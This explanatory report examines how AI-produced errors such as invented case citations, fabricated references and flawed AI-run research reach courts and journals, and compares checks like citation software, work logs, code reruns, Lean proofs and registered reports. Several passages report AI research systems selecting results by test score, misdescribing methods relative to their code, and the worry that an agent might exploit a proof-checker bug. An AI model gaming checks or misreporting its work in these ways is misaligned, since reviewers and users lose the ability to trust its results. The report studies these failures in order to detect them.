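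In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Busy judges often ask the winning side for a draft, so the side that would gain from an error writes the text, and the other side may see it only after the judge has signed. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and noted that 11 of the 15 case citations in the husband's appeal brief were also bogus.

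Something similar seems to have happened in California, where an appeal court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras* in May 2026. Charlotin's entry for the case lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, and records one invented case and one misdescribed legal rule.

Judges' own staff can also introduce errors. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Both orders contained false quotations, and the New Jersey order also misstated the outcomes of real cases. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both courts had issued the drafts without the usual review. That left only the parties to catch the errors, which they did because they had a reason to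 read the orders closely. Such errors might well have stayed if the losing side had no lawyer.

### Invented, misquoted and misdescribed cases

False legal authority takes three main forms, and each needs a different check. An invented case doesn't exist, so a search of a good database will usually expose it. A false quotation attributes words to a real decision that doesn't contain them, so a reader has to open the decision and search for the words. A misdescribed case is real and may be cited perfectly, but it doesn't support the claim. A reader can discover this only by reading the decision and understanding what the court held.

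Misdescription is common in the cases that courts catch. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim. But courts seem to rarely catch a filing whose only error is misdescription. Of the 50 late May entries, 28 recorded a misdescribed case or law, and 27 of those filings also contained an invented authority or a false quotation. The cruder errors probably often prompt a closer reading, which reveals the misdescription. Courts may also catch plenty of misdescribed cases but have no reason to mention AI, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before LLMs existed.

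Reading a cited case does not always settle whether the citation is sound, because lawyers are supposed to argue for their clients and a generous reading of a precedent can be legitimate. A case may also support the claim but come from the wrong jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it. A reader who only confirms that the case exists will miss all of these faults. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests of legal AI should check whether the authority supports the specific claim in the specific court on the relevant date.

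Even a lawyer who knows about an error may fix only its visible part. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing were false. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court ruled that deleting fake cases while keeping the statements of law they supported was not a correction.

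AI can invent evidence as well as law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to catch this, because a search of case law would not have exposed it.

### How often the research tools are wrong

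Many of the errors come from general chatbots, and newer ones have not always been better. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

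These rates count only citations that point to nonexistent cases or give the wrong case name, not false quotations or misdescribed cases. If errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one false citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and a 64% chance at 6.57%. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and free models are usually weaker than paid ones, so the figures don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

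Tools made for lawyers search a collection of legal sources before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model real cases to cint but doesn't ensure that it describes them correctly. In the best-known test, published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, commercial research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking such a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. It gave a reasonable-sounding answer and cited a real case that did not say what the tool claimed.

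The vendors have updated their products since that test, and independent figures for the current versions are hard to find. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides the nearest recent evidence. It tested eight systems that researchers assembled from standard parts, using questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or false claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such a claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code.

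The 8% figure may be too favourable. Das and colleagues also report a rate that counts only claims the source contradicts. This rate should be lower because it leaves out claims that are merely unsupported, but on the civil code it was 16.6%, twice as high. The two measures evidently classify the same claims differently, so the figures are better evidence that errors persist than of how often they occur. The models were also at least a year old.

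It is often unclear which tools cause the errors that reach court. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) says that most reported incidents come from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. But in Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Lawyers may check such a tool's answers less carefully because they trust its provider, although nobody has tested this with these filings.

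Invented cases keep reaching judges partly because models tend to offer the nearest match when the right authority is missing. Demir tested this with passages from US court opinions that describe what an earlier case held. The description was blanked out, and the model had to choose it from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir left the right description off the list and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six LLMs still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly small, inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better, but people might well use such models to check thousands of citations.

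When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. However, the share of passages unnecessarily sent for human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Software that checks citations

Software could read every filing before a judge does. To test this, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson assembled 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of them: invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. The other 300 were statements LLMs had previously made about what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

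The table gives the results for two AI agents that could search legal databases and the web. The last two rows are a rough estimate for a more realistic workload, where 5% of citations contain an error, compared with about a quarter in the test set. The estimate assumes that the agents flag sound citations as often as in the test.

| | GPT-5 in the Princeton system | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
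| Detection rate | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were right | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Errors found in 1,000 citations | about 42 | about 31 |
| False alarms in the same 1,000 citations | about 380 | about 60 |

A court would find more errors with the GPT-5 system than with Claude Code, but its staff would look up around nine sound citations for every false one, rather than about two. That might be acceptable if each lookup takes a few minutes, though neither system could safely reject a filing by itself. Stronger models released since would probably do better.

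GPT-5 found most invented cases and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Misdescribed cases may still be the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 found 83.2% of them. Many came from the 300 LLM statements, of which 258 were false, so a system that readily flagged statements as false would do well there. A subtle distortion in a long brief would be harder to catch.

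Many false alarms had more to do with gaps in CourtListener, the free collection of US court opinions that the agents relied on, than with the models' legal ability. Of 132 correct citations that a direct lookup could not find there, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66%, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers. In Canada, one free public database covers courts across the country, and a tribunal there has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson therefore recommend free access to all US opinions and automatic screening when people file.

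Screening citations at filing would add a check where there is none now. People without lawyers would also learn of a false citation before it did any harm. The clerk could return a list of doubtful citations and still accept the filing, since no one should lose the chance to be heard because of a mistaken flag.

### Rules that tell signers what to verify

Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for the law in a filing but doesn't specify how to check it. Some states have begun to make the duty to check explicit. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. In June, the Texas Supreme Court preliminarily approved a rule under which signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has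 proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, but had not adopted the change by October.

The wording affects whether a rule covers real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed. A signer could read Florida's phrase narrowly and confirm only that each case exists and has the right name, volume and page. The Texas proposal mentions holdings, so it more clearly covers what a case decided, although an exaggerated account of a real holding is not exactly fabricated. A rule aimed at misdescription, the most common hidden error, would ask signers to confirm that they have read the cited part of each decision.

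Courts disagree about whether they need certification rules for AI use. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered such a rule and declined to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit required a single firm that it had sanctioned to provide certification for two years. An extra certificate makes it harder to plead ignorance, but a lawyer who signs filings under Rule 11 without thinking may sign the certificate the same way.

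Another proposal would make the opponent's and the judge's work easier. Shay Elbaum suggests that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). An honest filer would discover that a case was invented when trying to get the copy. A dishonest one could generate a fake, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, so the copy would have to come from a court or a recognised database. The opponent could then focus on the harder task of checking whether the case supports the argument.

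## Which acceptance criteria make errors surface?

Acceptance criteria can require evidence that is harder to fake than good writing, such as experiment logs, a working demonstration of a software fault, or a proof that a computer can check. No such criterion exposes every error, and each adds work, so it helps to compare them by which errors they expose or miss, how much work they add, who does that work, and how anyone has tested them.

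Passing one check is weak evidence that AI output will pass the others. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 15 papers from each of five AI research systems. Recalculated scores matched the reported ones in 11 of the 12 DeepScientist papers tested, but 42 of that system's 201 references were invented. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references among 159, but its scores matched in only 5 of 12 papers. Checking only the references would have missed those mismatches. The researchers' own system came first or joint first on every check, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but this doesn't explain the contrast between two of its competitors.

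### Seeing the work behind a paper

Some flaws leave no trace in a finished paper, so a reviewer can find them only in the work record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the record helps, in an experiment that *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites. For each of four flaws, they assembled 100 projects with the flaw and 100 without, all by two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the flaw either in the paper alone or in the paper, logs and code together.

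| Flaw | Detection, paper alone | Detection, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsuitable benchmark, such as one that is too easy | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage: training on the test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse: reporting only the flattering measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection: reporting whichever attempt scored best on the test data | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
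| Overall | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

A false alarm rate of 30% is still high. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 have one of these flaws. At the overall rates, an auditor that saw only the papers would flag about 446, of which 47 (11%) would be flawed, hardly better than picking papers at random. An auditor that also saw the work record would flag about 348, of which 78 (22%) would be flawed. A flagged paper would be twice as likely to be flawed, but a person would still have to clear 270 sound papers.

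Another of the team's experiments shows why the paper reveals so little. The AI research systems try several versions of a study and choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 had never chosen that candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, because the chosen candidate may have scored well by luck, and a reader who sees only that candidate can't know that there were four others.

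The auditor had an easier task than a real reviewer. Its instructions named the flaw to look for, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, whereas a dishonest submitter would edit the logs to hide the flaw. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is far behind current models, which would probably do better with the same files.

Often too little evidence is recorded to check a claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether claims by four AI research systems matched the sources, code and experiments behind them. For the three systems built by others, the published counts add up to 344 checks. Of these, 14 found a definite mismatch and 172, or half, were inconclusive because the evidence was missing. The team's own system, which links each claim to its evidence as it works, had 3 mismatches and 26 inconclusive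 results in 362 checks. Most of its advantage therefore came from making claims possible to check. The audit is much weaker evidence that more of its claims were true.

The layout of the record also affects whether auditors notice errors. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), coding agents audited records from several AI research systems, with the same number of planted errors in each. One error raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary pointed to another file that held the true value. Another lowered an error rate from 43% to 34%, and five of nine auditors noticed. The true value was in the output of a notebook, not in the main table of results. A journal could make such errors easier to find by asking authors to list the source file and line for each headline number.

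Submitters put in most of the effort needed to keep a work record. An AI system can save its logs automatically, while a laboratory team may have to organise years of notes and remove patients' details. Reviewers then have more to read, so they may need an AI auditor to point them to the relevant files.

### Records that agree on a false result

A complete, well-organised record can still be false throughout. Dong tested this in November 2026 using 74 small scientific reports, each with a program, a run log, a results file and a note of the source of every number. Dong planted one fault in a copy of each. In 49 copies the documents disagreed with each other, and in the other 25 the same false number appeared in every document.

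A simple program that traced each number to its source found all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 fabrications. An LLM auditor flagged 23 of the fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case the code implied a result of 1, but the report gave 1,000. Two of the flags were based on wrong calculations, so the auditor correctly identified the fault in 21.

The LLM also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered reports. Dong checked these flags and found that eight pointed to real mistakes Dong had made when preparing the reports. The other four were false alarms, so the false-alarm rate was 5% rather than the apparent 16%. Other planted-error experiments may overstate false alarms in the same way unless someone checks the flags on supposedly clean items.

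Dong similarly found that a program and an LLM caught partly different faults in data. Of 140 tables with planted faults, the program, which applied rules from the documentation, flagged 92, the LLM flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Of 140 clean tables, the program flagged none and the LLM flagged four. The LLM noticed, for instance, that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it missed all 40 tables in which Dong had duplicated rows or shuffled the column to be predicted, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows.

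Auditors also need to know exactly what a submission is supposed to do. In a third study, the LLM flagged 68.7% of correct scientific programs, partly because it checked each against a whole problem when the task was only one step. When Dong rewrote the task around that step, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, though the detection rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

A vague task can also hide real errors. On ordinary programming problems, the LLM read each program eight separate times and caught 30% of the faulty programs that had passed the visible tests, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of correct ones. Three families of models together missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written task did not determine the correct behaviour. If they are right, a clearer specification would have helped more than closer reading.

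No human rated any of the findings in these studies. The files were also small, so the LLM could often work out a result without running the program. That would be impossible for a large simulation, which someone would have to run.

### Looking up references

An automatic reference check takes seconds and exposes many fabricated citations, but the citation audits and the tests of court citation tools also produced many false alarms.

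In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 references are fabricated. A check with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 147 references. About 48 of these would be fabricated, so about two-thirds of the flagged references would be real. The table shows the effect of improving each rate.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fabrications flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
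|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 99% | 1% | 49.5 | 99.5 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 47.5 | 9.95 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, whereas better detection barely changes it. If each genuine reference independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a paper whose 40 references are all genuine has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject about a third of such papers.

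People have to confirm the flags, but at five minutes each, confirming 147 flags takes about 12 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 references. Running a second automatic check on the flagged references would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Two checks that rely on the same database will both flag a real book that the database lacks.

Authors are best placed to run the check because they know which work they meant to cite and can correct a wrong entry before submitting. The journal can also run it with little effort, in case they didn't.

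Even after a perfect check of this kind, someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim. Authors could make this easier by quoting the passage behind each central claim, so that reviewers would still have to judge what it means but wouldn't have to search for it. Similarly, each number in Dong's reports carried a quotation from its source file, and a program confirmed that the quoted words were there. A planted-error experiment could test whether reviewers catch more misused sources when they are given the passages.

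### Running a demonstration

For a software vulnerability report, the equivalent criterion is a reproducible demonstration. The reporter supplies the exact version and settings, an input or short program that triggers the fault, and the result the maintainer should see. The maintainer runs it on an unmodified copy of the software, preferably on an isolated machine, because a stranger's code may be harmful. If the reported result doesn't appear, the maintainer can send the report back without searching the source code for the alleged flaw. The demonstration works as a check only if the maintainer runs it, because a report can include invented evidence, as curl's maintainers found.

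A demonstration is evidence because it fails if the claim is false, however little effort went into it. So although AI has made demonstrations much easier to write, this doesn't weaken them as evidence the way it weakened polished prose.

A working demonstration doesn't settle how serious a fault is, because it might depend on access that an attacker would never have. Some real faults are hard to trigger on demand, for example when they depend on the exact timing of two operations. A project that refused every report without a demonstration would miss some of these. It could instead deal with demonstrated faults first and ask for a detailed explanation of the others.

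### Rerunning the code behind a paper

Rerunning a paper's code serves a similar purpose, and AI agents have made this possible on a large scale. In summer 2026, the AI company Hugging Face organised an event to reproduce papers from ICML, the machine-learning conference. Under the instructions in *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), participants were to pick a paper, give it to a coding agent and publish a log of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then assessed the logs.

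Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Participants didn't need to be specialists. The winner manages cybersecurity risk at a bank, according to *Researchers presented 6000 papers at a major meeting* (Zhao, 2026).

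The failures don't mean that half of the papers were wrong, because some lacked the code or data that an agent needed, and participants often tested claims on a smaller scale than the original researchers had. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. The verified claims are uncertain too, because an automated judge may accept a plausible log of a badly run experiment. An organiser would do better to ask the authors to explain a failed rerun than to reject the paper because of it.

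The event was cheap for what it covered. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, a total of at most $15,000, or about $7 per paper. This doesn't count participants' time or what they paid for their own AI tools. Experiments that need weeks of computing or a physical laboratory would cost far more.

People may still be needed to direct the work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team at assessing reproducibility in quantitative social science, and its title is its main finding. Agents have improved quickly, so the gap between AI-led teams and the others may have narrowed since the experiment.

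Rerunning the code exposes scores that it doesn't produce, but a flawed method will usually give the same flawed result again. For example, a program that trains on its test data can reproduce its inflated score. The code may also implement a different method from the one in the paper. In the *ScientistOne* audit, 11 of DeepScientist's 12 scores matched on rerun, but the described method matched the code in only 5 of 15 papers. A reviewer who relied on the reruns would have accepted papers that reported accurate scores but misdescribed the method.

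### How Lean accepts a proof

Mathematics allows the strictest criterion. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software such as Lean. They write both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from axioms or earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however elegantly the proof is written.

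On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for referees to read.

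The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each one:

- **The formal statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
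- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The third criterion guards against a change to the theorem, but detecting hidden assumptions requires a separate check of the axioms. If an author added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the proof would take one line, and the kernel would accept it. Lean's comparison tool therefore takes a list of permitted axioms as well as the names of the theorems to compare. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics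 uses and confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled. One independent checker went through the complete proof in under half an hour.

Several checkers are necessary because a checker can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs, helped by better AI models. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but the possibility led him to create con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It was one of two such checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

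### What people still check in a formal proof

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches the author's claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only 24 lines to read, including the list of axioms and some related theorems, though the reader also has to trust Mathlib's definitions of the terms.

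Even a short formal statement can contain a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude this point, and two other mathematicians noticed the omission. If the assigned value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value is about −0.98, so the omission did no harm.

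A statement that is easier than the author claims is more dangerous than one that is accidentally false, because it can pass every check, whereas nobody can prove a false statement in a consistent system. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of those 290 files (13%) do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might assume that it did.

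How much people have to read varies enormously. Someone must read about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement in a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups. As of early November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions.

Most of the work falls to submitters, who have to write the formal proof, although AI now does much of the writing. Checkers need large computers for the longest proofs. *Xena* describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Submitters could also make the remaining human work easier. A contributor in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* suggests that they supply a separate file with the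 statement, using only Mathlib, so that everyone can see what the proof has to match.

Few submissions outside mathematics can meet this criterion. A formal proof can establish that a program follows its specification or that an equation has a certain solution, but not that the specification is what users need, that the equation describes a real material or that the result deserves publication.

### Judging the design before the results

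When a study has no formal proof and is too expensive to repeat, a journal can check its design before the work begins. For a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so reviewers can point out a missing control group while there is still time to add one. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have little reason to try many analyses and report the most impressive, because publication doesn't depend on the result.

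Reviewers see only a plan, so they face some of the same difficulty as a grant panel. But they only need to judge whether the study could answer its question. They don't have to predict whether the idea will succeed, which reviewers of AI research ideas did badly.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis received support in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the ordinary papers probably leave out many failures. But many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because their authors doubted the original findings, and this may explain part of the gap. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate registered reports and comparable papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for the rigour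 of their methods and about the same for novelty. Neither study assigned researchers to a format at random, so more careful researchers may have preferred registered reports.

Dong's audit study used preregistration, a weaker form of the same idea in which researchers record their plan in advance but no journal reviews it. The paper reports that five hypotheses failed by the rules Dong had set beforehand. Without the registered plan, readers could not have known whether the paper had left out any such failures.

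Registered reports add a round of review and delay the start of the study, which burdens students and researchers on short contracts. They also don't reveal invented data or faulty code. A dishonest team could run the study first and submit the plan afterwards. This is especially easy for computer experiments, which an AI agent may finish overnight. For those, organisers could keep the test data private and run each submitted program on it once, so that authors couldn't choose among several test scores.

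### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it exposes | What it misses | What it costs | Who bears the cost | How anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work record | Undisclosed choices and reports that disagree with the logs | Results that are false throughout the record | Saving and organising files, then reading them | Mainly submitters, then reviewers | Known flaws in AI-run projects: accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0% |
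| Reference check | Sources that do not exist | Real sources that do not support the claim | Seconds per reference, plus minutes per flag | Authors before submission, or the gate | Large citation audits and planted errors |
| Reproducible demonstration | Software faults that do not occur | How serious a fault is | Writing the demonstration and running it safely | Reporters and maintainers | Mostly the experience of software projects |
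| Rerunning code | Scores that the code does not produce | Flawed methods that give the same result again | From a few dollars to weeks of computing | Whoever reruns the code | AI agents' attempts on 2,226 ICML papers |
| Formal proof | Invalid steps in an argument | A formal statement that differs from the author's claim | Writing the proof, and large computers for long ones | Mainly submitters | Several independent checkers on the same proof |
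| Registered report | Weak designs and selective reporting | Invented data, faulty code and plans written afterwards | An extra round of review and a later start | Authors and reviewers | Comparisons with ordinary papers, without random assignment |

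## Do penalties, disclosure rules and submission limits work?

Many reviewers don't have time to check submissions carefully, so organisers have also tried to change what people submit. They punish fabricated references, ask authors to declare their use of AI, and limit how many papers one person can submit. None of these measures tests a paper's claims, so they reduce errors only if submitters respond by checking their own work, or if reviewers are left with enough time to check more of it. There is little sign of either so far, but many of the rules are only months old.

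### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

A submitter who thinks only of their own interests will check the work if

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of checking.

The chance of being caught depends on how often unchecked work contains an error and how often the gate catches it. Suppose an author has 40 references and needs five minutes to check each, or 200 minutes in all. If 5% of unchecked reference lists contain a fabrication and the gate catches half of those, the chance of being caught is 2.5%. To make checking worthwhile, the penalty must then exceed 8,000 minutes of work, or about 133 hours. Many papers take longer than that to write, so rejection alone might be enough. If the gate catches only 15%, the penalty must exceed 444 hours. Zhao and colleagues found that roughly this share of fabricated references disappeared between preprint and journal.

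Making the check easier has the same effect as raising the penalty. If a program cut the author's work to ten minutes, a penalty equivalent to 22 hours would be enough, even at the lower detection rate.

Some people won't respond to any realistic penalty. An author who believes that LLMs never invent sources doesn't expect to be caught. Others have little to lose, like the banned curl reporters, who could open new accounts. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were especially common among small and early-career teams. If those authors don't know the risk, a warning and a free reference checker may do more good than a heavier punishment.

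### Rejections and suspensions

The language-processing conference ACL imposed a severe penalty for false references, rejecting over 100 papers it had already accepted. It did so whether a person or an LLM had produced the false reference, and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ICLR also rejected 2026 submissions for invented references or extensive undisclosed LLM use, but only when a committee member found concrete evidence. ICLR (2026) rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, about 4%, without full review. That figure covers all procedural and content violations, so it doesn't show how many submissions were rejected for false references.

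arXiv suspends authors for a year. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. arXiv finds suspect papers with detection software and through readers' complaints. After the year is over, authors can ask to return, but in some cases arXiv accepts only work that has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed, which gives each of them a reason to read the references.

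For a physicist who depends on arXiv, a year's suspension is a much greater loss than an afternoon spent checking, but the chance of escaping detection weakens the penalty. Research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson says that detection tools take work to test and soon become outdated, because AI systems improve and users adapt.

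Some authors still submit papers with obvious signs of unfinished work that a single reading would have caught. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers whose own text describes results as placeholders or leaves values to be filled in. One set of tables carried the note "All values are simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that such notes don't establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Authors submitted the ICLR papers in September 2026, about four months after arXiv's suspensions were reported. Thirty examples from one person's search can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the threat of punishment hasn't made every author read the paper before submitting it.

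Researchers could test the suspensions by comparing the trend in fabricated references on arXiv with the trend on preprint servers that kept their old rules. Without that comparison, a fall on arXiv would be ambiguous, because authors may be switching to better tools. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references and found that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. These tools still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. arXiv's penalty is unlikely to deter that, because it requires incontrovertible evidence, and a disputed reading of a source hardly meets that standard. An author who wants only to avoid suspension can run a reference checker without checking whether the papers support the claims.

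### Have court sanctions reduced invented cases?

Financial penalties for false citations in US courts have ranged from $5,000 in *Mata* to nearly $39,000 in a later New York case. Suppose a lawyer needs 75 minutes to look up 15 citations. At $300 an hour, that costs $375. If the penalty is $5,000, looking them up is worth the cost when the chance of being caught is above 7.5%. If the penalty is $39,000, the threshold is about 1%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation lowers both thresholds.

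Charlotin's list of cases has kept growing despite these penalties, but this doesn't prove that they failed. Suppose courts receive 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 2% of which contain an invented case, and 300,000 the next year, 1% of which do. The number of filings with invented cases rises from 2,000 to 3,000, even though the rate has halved. Judges may also impose heavier penalties because they see more invented cases, so penalties and invented cases could rise together even if the penalties deter some lawyers. The levelling-off in mid-2026 doesn't show that the penalties worked either, because the list may have missed more cases.

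Sanctions probably have the least effect on people without lawyers, who account for most of the US cases on the list. They have no licence to lose and often lack a database that would let them check quickly. A penalty large enough to deter them could also discourage people with sound claims from going to court.

### Why so few authors disclose AI use

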